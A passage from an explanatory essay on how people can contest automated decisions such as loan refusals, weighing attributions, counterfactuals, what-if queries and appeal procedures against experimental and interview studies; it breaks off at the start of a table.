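When people make the final decision, disagreement between models may not have affected the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models placed over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also had essays and references and never used the score as a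 cut-off, so the result is weak evidence about lenders that refuse applicants automatically.

### False records and missing facts

The second kind of evidence is proof that an incorrect feature value, such as the stranger's late payments, changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem for this case assumes that the model is correct, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny this.

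This argument conflicts with the previous one. When the applicant offers a corrected record, she says that the lender's model is right but its data is wrong, whereas citing 30 dissenting models means accepting the data and questioning the model. She may want to keep both arguments available, but she can't base a single objection on both.

The third kind, overruling evidence, is a fact that the model doesn't use but that would change the decision if someone took it into account. A student whose essay was flagged for cheating by software might produce early drafts and the version history. The loan applicant might show ten years of rent paid on time, which isn't part of the formula. She would accept that her score is right for the three features but argue that the decision should take more into account. This is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a lender has misjudged an applicant,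 because nobody can yet know whether she will repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that adding features to ideal predictions does not increase mistaken decisions on average. Of the 100 people, 40 would repay, but the lender refuses them all because it requires a chance of repayment above one half. Suppose 30 of the 100 can show good rent records, and 25 of them would repay. The lender can now approve those 30, and its mistakes fall from 40 to 20, with five bad loans and 15 refusals of people who would have repaid.

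The theorem is false for some thresholds, although it is stated for all of them. Suppose a cautious lender requires a chance of repaying above 80 percent and approves 100 people, of whom 82 repay, so it makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 50, with 45 people who would repay in the first and 37 in the second. The second group's chance of repaying is 74 percent, so the lender refuses it. The lender now makes five bad loans and 37 mistaken refusals, for a total of 42 mistakes.

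The principle still holds if we weigh mistakes as this lender does. An 80 percent threshold makes sense for a lender that considers a bad loan four times as bad as refusing a good one. With mistakes weighted this way, their total falls from 72 to 57. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, although it may lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid.

The lender has no model that includes rent, so the applicant has to explain why her rent record should change the lender's estimate, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender has most reason to listen when its model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about her.

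### What would have got her the loan

Counterfactual explanations seem like a simpler option. Any one of three changes would have been enough to get the applicant approved: an income of 0.74, a credit history of 0.65, or late payments of 0.05 or less. Income needs the smallest change on the formula's scales, so a lender that sends only the nearest counterfactual would tell her only about income.

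That would help with recourse, since she could look for better-paid work or wait for her credit history to lengthen. But it isn't evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the lender could give a similar explanation to everyone it refuses, including people who would certainly have defaulted. A counterfactual shows how far she is from the approval threshold, but it doesn't establish that the threshold is in the right place or that her file is accurate.

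Huang and Grote examine which mistakes a counterfactual could reveal. Their clearest case is discrimination. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he may need nothing more to contest the decision. The change doesn't have to be the smallest one that would have got him the interview, because race should not have mattered at all.

Kyle Behm's case was harder. A lawsuit alleged that personality tests led employers to reject people with mental health conditions such as his bipolar disorder. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his illness caused the result and that the result had little to do with the job.

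A full search for discrimination soon requires many tests. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Somebody would have to change both features together to find this out. With five forbidden features, each with one alternative value, there are 31 combinations to test.

A counterfactual can also reveal that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would be lower if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis is overruling evidence, and the counterfactual showed him that it was relevant,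 but he needed a lot of medical knowledge to see the connection.

Whether counterfactuals reveal an error in the data depends on luck. If the lender told the loan applicant that late payments of 0.05 or less would have been enough, she would know something was wrong, since she has none. Counterfactuals about her income and credit history would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

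### Letting her ask the questions

In all these cases, the lender selects the counterfactual even though the applicant knows which one she needs. Huang and Grote would let her submit a limited number of what-if queries, each asking the lender to run the model on inputs she specifies. Behm could have tested a higher personality score and then a different race. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar recommendation for checking whether a corrected record changes the outcome.

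Huang and Grote acknowledge that people may not know what to ask. They compare this to a patient with a headache who knows her own life but not which part of it matters. They therefore propose case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who could suggest queries and recognise a useful answer. If only a few queries are available, the applicant and her case worker could start with the most plausible suspicion, or spread the queries over different kinds of feature.

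The limit exists because answers can reveal the model or private information about the people in its training data. For example, anyone who knew the general form of the loan formula could recover all four of its numbers from four queries that returned scores. Recovering a real credit model would take far more queries, and an answer of "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less than a score. The applicant needs only one such answer, about a record with no late payments.

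### What a lender might object

Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason to refuse a single query about a false record, though a better reason to refuse unlimited access. Gaming is a more serious worry, because people who learn how a model works can adjust their features to suit it. Huang and Grote note that already privileged people find this easiest, so inequality could grow. This objection is weaker against contesting than against recourse, because an applicant who corrects her file has to prove that the correction is true.

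Providing this evidence would add costs. A lender would have to train extra models, each of which may have to meet legal standards, and read whatever evidence applicants sent in, and someone would have to pay the case workers. Critics also object that nobody demands this much of human loan officers. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest is nearly meaningless without such evidence, and that a decision maker who can't afford to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote demand less and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

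A lender willing to bear the cost might still reject the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues assume the lender wants to find the applicants who will repay, and they admit that when the two sides' interests conflict, it is unclear who should supply the evidence and who should mediate. The lender would presumably train the 100 models itself, and could pick 100 that all refused the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to any applicant's features, but someone would have to check that the lender did so.

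The three kinds of evidence also differ in how strongly they oblige the lender to change its decision. If correcting a proven error changes the outcome, the lender has little choice but to reverse the refusal, unless it rejects its own model's result. Freiesleben and colleagues treat predictive multiplicity as grounds for reversal too, but nobody has established what share of models must produce a different outcome. Frohnapfel and colleagues ask only for human oversight of high-conflict cases. That is the safer conclusion, because differences between models can't show that this particular refusal was wrong.

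### Attributions as a place to start

Defenders of attributions can accept the theorems and still argue that an explanation needn't prove anything if it helps people see where to look. Freiesleben and colleagues partly agree, and allow that signs of an error on a similar case could be a starting point. But an absurd LIME weight would barely meet even Huang and Grote's weaker standard, evidence that should trigger a review, because nearly every model makes errors on some cases similar to nearly anyone's.

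The reply works better when the attribution leads the applicant to other evidence, particularly overruling evidence. She can check her file for false records, but the file doesn't list the facts that the lender left out, so she has to work out which of her circumstances the model might have misread. If she learned that her short credit history counted most against her, she would have a reason to send her rent records. She would learn this only if the lender compared her with the second approved applicant. If the lender compared her with the first, income would count most, and she would probably send payslips that confirm what the lender already knows.

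## The case that contesting depends on procedure

Whether the applicant sends payslips or rent records, someone at the lender must read them and have the power to act on them. Glenn Rodríguez worked out which answer had raised his COMPAS score, but his score was the same at his next parole hearing. His experience supports the view that a challenge depends mainly on who hears it, what they may change and whether the decision maker must give reasons, and less on the explanation of the model.

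Most of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed treated contesting an algorithm's decision much like contesting a person's, with the same processes and an emphasis on human review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws similar lessons from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. Its questions for designers include who has standing to appeal, what counts as a fair hearing, and whether review by an algorithm would produce the same decision again.

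In the loan example, the outcome depends on the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who may only check the lender's arithmetic will get 0.29 again and uphold the refusal, but one who may correct the file will get 0.39 and approve the loan. If the late payments were hers, she would need a reviewer who could consider her rent record, or one who could change the formula if she objected to rewarding long credit histories at all. The lender could send her the same explanation in all four situations.

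### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation helps someone understand how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons why the decision is right. Henin and Le Métayer (2022) drew this distinction, and *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) illustrates it with a bank that refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debt is too high relative to her income. The justification is that lending to her would violate the bank's responsible lending policy, which protects people from debts they can't afford. She could dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has her debts wrong, or the justification by arguing that a fair-lending norm should override the policy.

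(Huang and Grote use "justification" for the defence of a whole model. Here it means the reasons for one decision.)

An attribution explains a decision without justifying it. A contribution of −0.08 for late payments, for example, gives no reason why a lender should count them. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is supposed to be correct helps a person contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) likewise argues that contesting requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system.

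Someone who objects to a rule does need a justification, since nobody can argue with a policy that the decision maker hasn't stated. But a justification usually takes the file as given. If a stranger's late payments appear in an applicant's file by mistake, the lender could still say that people with this many late payments often default, which is a good reason to refuse the stranger. The applicant needs to know that the lender refused her because of an entry in her file, and she is more likely to learn that from an explanation.

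### A dispute that a computer can follow

Leofante and colleagues want software to handle the whole exchange. In their scheme, the system that made the decision must be able to explain it and correct mistakes. The person contesting it needs grounds for her objection, and the two sides need a way to communicate. Leofante and colleagues note that she can object to the output without an explanation, but needs one to object to the reasoning behind it or to the model as a whole.

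They propose building this with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack or support others. A formal rule then determines which arguments stand. The loan dispute might contain four:

1. The lender refuses the loan because her score is 0.29, below the threshold of 0.38.
2. The applicant replies that the late payments are a stranger's, and that without them she scores 0.39.
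3. The lender answers that the credit bureau lists the payments under her name.
4. The applicant points out that the bureau's entry has someone else's date of birth.

One common rule is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject the arguments those attack, and repeat with the rest. Nothing attacks the fourth argument, so the rule accepts it and rejects the third. It then accepts the second and rejects the first, which overturns the refusal. But if the lender closed the case before she could mention the date of birth, the rule would accept the third argument and she would lose. The software would apply the rule correctly both times, so the result would depend on whether she had a right of reply.

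The rule also can't establish whose date of birth is on the entry, so someone has to check. In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues propose machines that would assess the grounds people offer, though they expect that combining existing tools into a complete system will take considerable engineering work. Diakopoulos thinks AI systems can't and shouldn't judge these disputes.

They also set aside objections to the input data as "trivial", because correcting an input doesn't require changing the model. That makes sense for a paper about revising models, but Rodríguez's whole problem was getting an input corrected, which was an administrative matter rather than a computational one.

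### What accused homeowners wanted to know

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays about what they would need to contest a decision. Seven had low AI literacy, seven medium and seven high. Each read a fictional letter in which their city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

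The participants then received information about the AI system behind the warning. The system was based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. The information included a simulated SHAP explanation with seven features. The street contributed most to the risk score (+3.87), followed by whether the person who reported the home was anonymous (+2.5). Floor area and number of rooms contributed less.

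All 21 participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the SHAP explanation did not give the kind of reason they were looking for. One participant asked what rule they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had complied with it.

None of the seven features records whether anyone rented the home. A better attribution would not have shown this either, because the system only estimates which reports deserve investigation. The civil servants who investigate would have to find proof of a rental. A loan applicant's case is different because the lender is predicting her behaviour, not accusing her of anything. For her, the model's features are much closer to the lender's actual reasons.

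The simulated explanation was also a poor example of its kind. It gave no reference and none of the owner's values, so nobody could have used it to find a false record. The researchers left out features that the law explicitly protects, such as gender, although the same information sheet listed gender among the system's data. So participants couldn't have learned from the scores whether gender had counted against them.

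A person with the right background could still have objected to the weights, because the two largest contributions came from the street and the anonymity of the report, which have nothing to do with the owner's conduct. But it was mainly participants with experience in AI fairness who saw the weights as something to contest, and only two of the 21 worked on AI from that perspective. People with low AI literacy mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they were unsure how they would use the information.

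Participants were clearer about the procedure they wanted. They generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unusual situations and, unlike an algorithm, might change the outcome. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them. They also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One suggested that the city discuss the case with the owner before sending any warning.

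These were reactions to an imaginary letter, and every participant had at least a bachelor's degree. A few admitted they wouldn't have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it. People facing a real penalty might read more carefully, but people with less education might find the material harder to use.

### The people who make an appeal work

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed 44 people, including people who had faced real denials. Some were applicants for housing assistance in and around Boston. Others were members of the Irula, an Indigenous community near Chennai, India, who were seeking the land deeds they needed before they could build homes. The rest were officials, lawyers, case managers and charity workers. No algorithm made these decisions, so the study concerns the appeals system that an algorithm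 would join.

The researchers concluded that an explanation is necessary but not enough to contest a decision. One mother in the Boston area appealed successfully after the housing authority denied her priority status. She said afterward that she still didn't understand why it had denied her, but her case manager had understood and guided her through the appeal. A person can therefore benefit from an explanation she can't use herself, as long as someone helping her can use it.

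Lawyers changed what applicants said as well as what they knew. A tenant facing the loss of her housing assistance might apologise and promise that it won't happen again. One lawyer described instead offering the housing authority a plan, including a new medical assessment and a change of medication, to give it a reason to believe the problem would stop. Another said that applicants often have a good legal defence they don't know about, such as a right to reasonable accommodation of a disability. Officials aren't supposed to require the legal term, but an applicant who doesn't use it may get no help.

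Near Chennai, applicants often struggled to get officials to admit that an application existed. Charity workers kept copies and had officials sign and date them at each follow-up meeting. When that failed, they could file a request under India's right-to-information law, or a lawyer could ask the state's high court to force a decision. In one case, women whose husbands had disappeared could not get widows' benefits because they had no death certificates. The district's senior official refused them repeatedly, but gave way after they protested together and attracted media attention. They already knew which document was missing, so a clearer explanation would not have helped them.

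Diakopoulos reports similar resistance from organisations that use AI. In a 2026 study of dozens of real disputes, Pi and others found that operators denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information, closed complaint channels and delayed. A lender that did these things could send a perfect attribution with every refusal and still never reverse a decision.

Some applicants did not want to appeal. The mother who won said she wouldn't do it again, because she was grateful to be in the United States and didn't want to bother anyone. For people like her, preventing the mistake may be better. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the project, recommends that systems ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold, and offer to connect applicants with someone who can help. If the lender had shown the loan applicant her record and asked her to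 confirm it before deciding, she would have had nothing to contest.

### When an appeal changes nothing

An appeal procedure does not always make people feel better treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people feel more in control or see the algorithm's decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

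This is a problem for the view that adding an appeal form makes a system contestable, but less so for the view that the reviewer's powers matter. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether appeals correct mistakes. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, but also to the goal of moderating content, to automation itself and to the system's inconsistency. Reinstating one post would not have answered those broader objections. That may be why the appeals did so little to improve people's opinions, though the experiment doesn't establish it.

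In later workshops for *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked people from communities that had experienced problems with moderation to design something better. Their designs emphasised representation, better communication and compassion. In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are examined real appeals on Instagram and TikTok by users such as activists and sex educators, and found worrying loopholes in the platforms' automated processes.

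Replacing the automated reviewer with a person might help. Karusala and colleagues cite work by Lyons and others in which people favoured human review because it allows more dialogue and influence. But in Karusala and colleagues' own interviews, lawyers said they coached clients to answer briefly and avoid outbursts, because they expected a hearing officer to find the housing authority more credible than the tenant. The hearing officer they interviewed was confident that she decided on legal grounds and not on how people behaved. Both accounts may be sincere, and interviews can't show which describes the hearings better.

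A reviewer who hears one case also can't do much about a system that is wrong about thousands of people. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation to advise on a French system that scores welfare recipients for possible fraud. The system covers 13 million households, and officials select about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. The experts distinguished individual from collective challenges, and stressed that neither explanations nor appeals are effective if the policy behind a system is flawed.

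Yurrita and colleagues' participants also thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. Amsterdam's experience with another program, Smart Check, supports this view. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the program disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents who had applied for welfare, often without a clear reason or an effective way to object. The city suspended it after mounting criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers, so the public campaign helped people who had no useful way to appeal individually.

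### A hearing with nothing to say

Defenders of explanations can reply that a procedure is of little use without information. If the loan applicant knew nothing about her file or her score, she could only say that she is reliable and wants the loan, even to a sympathetic reviewer with full authority to reverse the refusal. *Designing for Contestation* makes the same point in its legal setting, describing an explanation as a base from which people can meaningfully contest a decision. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes fraud-detection systems around the world that wrongly accused thousands of benefit recipients. The systems were both opaque and largely unaccountable to the people they accused, so these cases don't show which failing did more harm.

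The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that the missing information is an attribution. The table lists what people in these studies asked for or relied on. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies included, describes social counsellors helping to design an interface for understanding and challenging a welfare fraud system.

| Information | Who wanted or used it | Whether an attribution supplies it |
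|---|---|---|
| Proof that they had broken a rule | Homeowners | No |
| The policy behind the decision | Homeowners | No |
| The data the system used | Homeowners with more AI literacy | Partly: it names features, but may omit their values |
| The reason for a denial, so that an appeal can answer it | Housing lawyers | Partly: it may not show which factor was decisive |
| How the procedure works | Social counsellors | No |
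| How predictions change when the inputs change | Social counsellors | Not reliably, but running the model does |
| Similar cases in which the system was wrong | Homeowners | No |

Of these studies, the one with counsellors is the most encouraging about explanations. The researchers worked with the counsellors in three stages, from finding out what they needed to testing a detailed version of the interface. Human intervention remained crucial, but explanations could help counsellors find reasons to contest a decision and discuss the decision with their clients. The counsellors wanted explanations that were short, easy to understand and written with thought for how a client might feel reading them. They also valued being able to explore the model's predictions, much like the what-if queries Huang and Grote recommend.

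Counsellors see many cases, which gives them an advantage over the people they help. The loan applicant has only one letter, and may assume that the stranger's late payments got into their file through a one-off error. A debt adviser with fifty letters from the same lender might notice that several clients with common surnames deny the late payments counted against them, and suspect that the lender is matching records by name. The attributions would help the adviser find those clients, unless the lender had calculated them by comparing the clients with people who paid equally late.

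## Experiments on whether people who see explanations find errors or appeal

A debt adviser with fifty letters can help her clients only if she reads the attributions correctly, notices when one conflicts with what a client tells her, and gets the client to object. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments. People who succeed at one step may still fail at the next. They can understand how a model scored them but miss that the score is wrong, or suspect a mistake but decide not to appeal.

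People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor measure of how well they understand. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people who had received answers to their questions about an algorithmic decision system rated their understanding highly, but meant different things by "understanding". Some justified a high rating only with general remarks, such as that the media talk a lot about artificial intelligence. Experiments that ask questions with right and wrong answers are more informative.

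### Understanding a prediction

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory test of SHAP on 80 volunteers who knew little about AI or insurance. The volunteers advised an imaginary customer who wanted to know how an insurer had priced her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each feature, showing how much it had raised or lowered her price.

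Some volunteers also received context: an introduction to the system, an expert's note on why each feature matters to insurers, and a card explaining that gender played no part. Others could explore by sorting the cards, for instance to bring forward the features Marianne could change, and by opening a page showing what she would pay if one feature had a different value. A third group had both additions and a fourth had neither. All the volunteers judged 22 statements true or false, or said they didn't know, with the cards still in front of them.

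| Interface | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Someone guessing at random would get 11 statements right on average. Context raised the average score by 1.15 correct answers, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and exploration didn't raise it. But both made people significantly more satisfied, and the most satisfied group was not the one with the best understanding. Every volunteer saw SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether the values helped.

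Bove and colleagues note that an earlier study by Cheng and others found the opposite, with interacting with a model improving people's understanding but not their satisfaction. They suggest that people expect insurers to be secretive and so are pleased by any openness. That could explain the higher satisfaction in their own study, but not why exploring failed to improve understanding.

The choice of questions may explain it better. The statements were about which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether they would affect someone else in the same way, but the exploration pages mainly showed what the price would be if a feature changed. Cheng and others used a model of college admissions. According to *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), they measured understanding by having people simulate the model. Practice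 at changing inputs should help with such tasks.

A page like this would be more useful to the loan applicant than the SHAP card it came with, because it would answer her what-if query about a record with no late payments. But none of the volunteers was looking for a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether she would find the page or see why it mattered.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 adults to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got only the AI's prediction, with no explanation. The others also got feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, or a counterfactual with a range of values.

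In the first round, participants saw the details of each house, the prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Those who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation (regression coefficient −0.164). The reductions for single-value counterfactuals (−0.123) and importance scores (−0.097) could be due to chance. The three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior. The experiment therefore doesn't show that importance scores help, or that they are worse than the alternatives.

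The first round is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because participants could reduce their errors just by staying close to the AI's prediction, which was generally more accurate than their own. The second round tested more directly whether they had learned how the AI worked. Participants saw only the details of the house and had to guess what the AI would predict, and no group did better than another.

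In the last round, participants could let the AI answer for them, and those who had seen ranges did so far more often than those who had seen no explanation. Seeing ranges multiplied a person's odds of choosing the AI by an estimated factor of about 54, though that figure can't be precise with only 236 people in four groups. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features. The ranges may have helped in the first round partly by making people rely on a prediction that was usually better than their own.

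VanNostrand and colleagues also found an advantage for ranges, in a setting closer to the applicant's. They showed 252 people mock loan refusals and asked twelve questions with right answers. People told a range of incomes that would have led to approval, for example, understood the system better and were more confident than people told a single such income. The experiment compared counterfactuals only with each other, so it isn't evidence for or against attributions.

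In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed, and to choose courses for them to take before reapplying. A plain list of the features that had mattered most led to about as many successful reapplications as a counterfactual did. Adding how important each feature was brought no significant improvement.

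Participants nevertheless liked the plain list least in every experiment. The result concerns recourse, so it doesn't show whether the sizes would help someone contest a refusal.

### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

People given importance scores for a whole model predicted its behaviour more accurately but were less likely to detect its mistakes, according to VanNostrand and colleagues' account of a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others. In the snow experiment, by contrast, LIME helped students recognise what was wrong with a classifier. But the researchers had given the classifier one glaring flaw, and most wrong predictions about people have no such visible cause.

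In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) trained a boosted tree model to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, using six features from the COMPAS records, such as age and number of prior convictions. They then recruited 559 people online, who each read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated the risk from 0 to 10. The profiles also included race and gender, which the model did not use.

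One group saw only the profiles, and a second also saw the model's score. Each of four more groups saw the profiles, the score and a different kind of explanation. A "complete" SHAP list sorted all the features into those that raised the defendant's risk above the average and those that lowered it, with the most important first. A "selective" list gave only the top feature on each side. "Diverse" counterfactuals were three altered profiles that would have switched the model's rating from high risk to low or from low to high. "Selective" counterfactuals could change only the defendant's age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

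The researchers scored each rating as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A participant who predicted a 70 percent risk for someone who did commit another crime would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| What people saw with the profile | Average score | Better than the model's score alone when the model was wrong | Judged the model's accuracy correctly | Judged its fairness correctly |
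|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 0.76 | (comparison) | No | No |
| Score and complete SHAP list | 0.76 | No | No | Yes |
| Score and selective SHAP list | 0.75 | No | No | No |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | No | No | No |

The model scored 0.80. People who saw only the profiles scored about 0.71, so seeing the model's score helped, but none of the explanations helped further. Answering 5 for everyone would score 0.75, and none of these groups did much better than that.

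The third column matters most for contesting a decision. When the model was wrong, either rating someone high-risk who committed no further crime or missing someone who did, diverse counterfactuals helped people correct it, but neither SHAP list did. One participant described lowering the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped. Counterfactuals may have helped by showing which cases were borderline, which a SHAP list doesn't show.

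The positive result for SHAP is that people who saw the complete list could tell how fair the model was. They tended to rate it less fair when the cases they had seen showed a larger gap between the shares of Black and white defendants it wrongly rated high-risk. People who saw only the top features couldn't do this, which is a small point against lenders' practice of shortening their lists.

The researchers ran 25 tests of how well people judged the model and themselves, and how well they adjusted to it. People in all five groups relied more on the model when it was more accurate. Two of the other 20 tests had favourable results, but chance alone would produce about one significant result. People who recognised that a model was unfair did not rely on it any less.

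Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 among people who saw only the score and 0.59 among those who saw diverse counterfactuals. Some said they expected any such algorithm to be racist. Their adjustments may have corrected a real bias or overcorrected, but they were based on a suspicion people had before reading any explanation.

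Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were in the position of someone reviewing a decision about another person. They had only the file, so they couldn't know if a conviction in it belonged to somebody else. A loan applicant knows whether she pays her bills late, so a SHAP list that was useless to a stranger could still be useful to her. This experiment doesn't test that.

### Objecting to a prediction that is right

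Reasons that look implausible can mislead reviewers in real jobs too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. A boosted tree model estimated each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more, and a counsellor could keep or change its rating. At three randomly chosen job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six most important features by SHAP value. At three others, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the risk score. The researchers later learned who had found work, so they could check every decision.

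The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but the counsellors evidently believed the opposite. Among the 5,728 people the model rated high-risk, counsellors with SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without it when college education was not on the list, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional drop came from cases where they overrode the model.

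This is the objection that a factor counts in an implausible direction, and here it made decisions worse. The counsellors were experienced and used their own knowledge, as the argument for explanations recommends, but nobody had told them why the model treated a degree as a risk. Wan and colleagues think people's beliefs could improve decisions in other settings if they contained information the model lacked, but that an organisation can't know in advance whether they will help or harm.

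The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only six centres, and differences between them may explain some of it. The researchers also inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the ratings they changed, instead of asking them. The evidence about attributions is still unusually direct, because the explanations were real SHAP values, the counsellors were doing their own jobs, and the outcomes showed who was right. A loan applicant who objects to a strange-looking factor could persuade a reviewer and still be wrong.

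### Deciding whether to appeal

Explanations can also make people less inclined to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

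On a seven-point scale, participants' average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Participants who saw an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing on average, since the midpoint of the scale is 4. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60.

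ResponseSource doesn't describe either explanation as a list of feature contributions, so the experiment is evidence about explanations in general. It also mentions no version of the scenario in which the ruling was wrong, so the fall in appeals could be good or bad.

It would be good if people had learned from the explanation that the ruling was sound, because dropping a hopeless case saves them time and leaves reviewers more time for other people. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), two participants called the explanation the foundation of an appeal, but one participant also remarked that it might show there was nothing to appeal against.

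The explanations may have made people trust the court whether or not it was right. Two results point that way. The explanation of how the AI worked gave people no information about their own case, yet it lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the explanation of the outcome did (0.93 points). The researchers also attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected, which they could feel even if the court had the wrong person's record.

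Neither result is conclusive. Learning that a system works carefully gives people some reason to believe its answer in a particular case, just as a patient may reasonably trust a test after learning how laboratories check it.

### Telling informed acceptance from misplaced trust

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. Without an explanation, half of the people wrongly refused would appeal, and so would half of the rest. The invented figures below show two effects an explanation could have.

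| | Appeals by the 900 correctly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals | Mistakes that nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Explanation that informs people | 270 | 80 | 350 | 20 |
| Explanation that only reassures them | 315 | 35 | 350 | 65 |

Total appeals could fall by 30 percent whether an explanation helps most wrongly refused applicants to appeal or discourages some of them from appealing. A researcher who counted only the total could not tell which had happened. Asking people how much they trust the lender wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because trust might rise in both.

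An experiment therefore has to include both correct and mistaken decisions, and compare the explanation's effect on each. In the loan example, every participant could receive the same file, with late payments of 0.5, and the same refusal. Half would first read a history in which they had sometimes paid late, and the other half a history in which they never had. The refusal would be correct under the lender's rule for the first half, but would depend on a false record for the second.

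Because the letters would be identical, people could respond differently only by comparing the letter with what they knew about themselves. The gap between the two appeal rates would measure how well they did this. If attributions inform people, the gap should be wider among participants who see them than among those who get a refusal without them. If attributions only reassure people, both rates should fall and the gap should stay the same or shrink.

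The experiment should test several letters. One could give the contributions from the comparison with the first approved applicant, in which late payments count for −0.08. Another could give those from the comparison with the third, in which late payments count for nothing. The difference in how participants respond would show how much a lender can gain from its choice of reference. Some participants should get only a copy of their file, to show whether the scores add anything. The results would apply only to false records. Discrimination would need its own experiment, because a person who suspects it has to notice something different.

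Ibrahim and colleagues compared correct and mistaken predictions, but their participants were judging strangers, and the study measured corrections instead of appeals. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather have evaluate them. Each system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants, and the other attributes varied independently.

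| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
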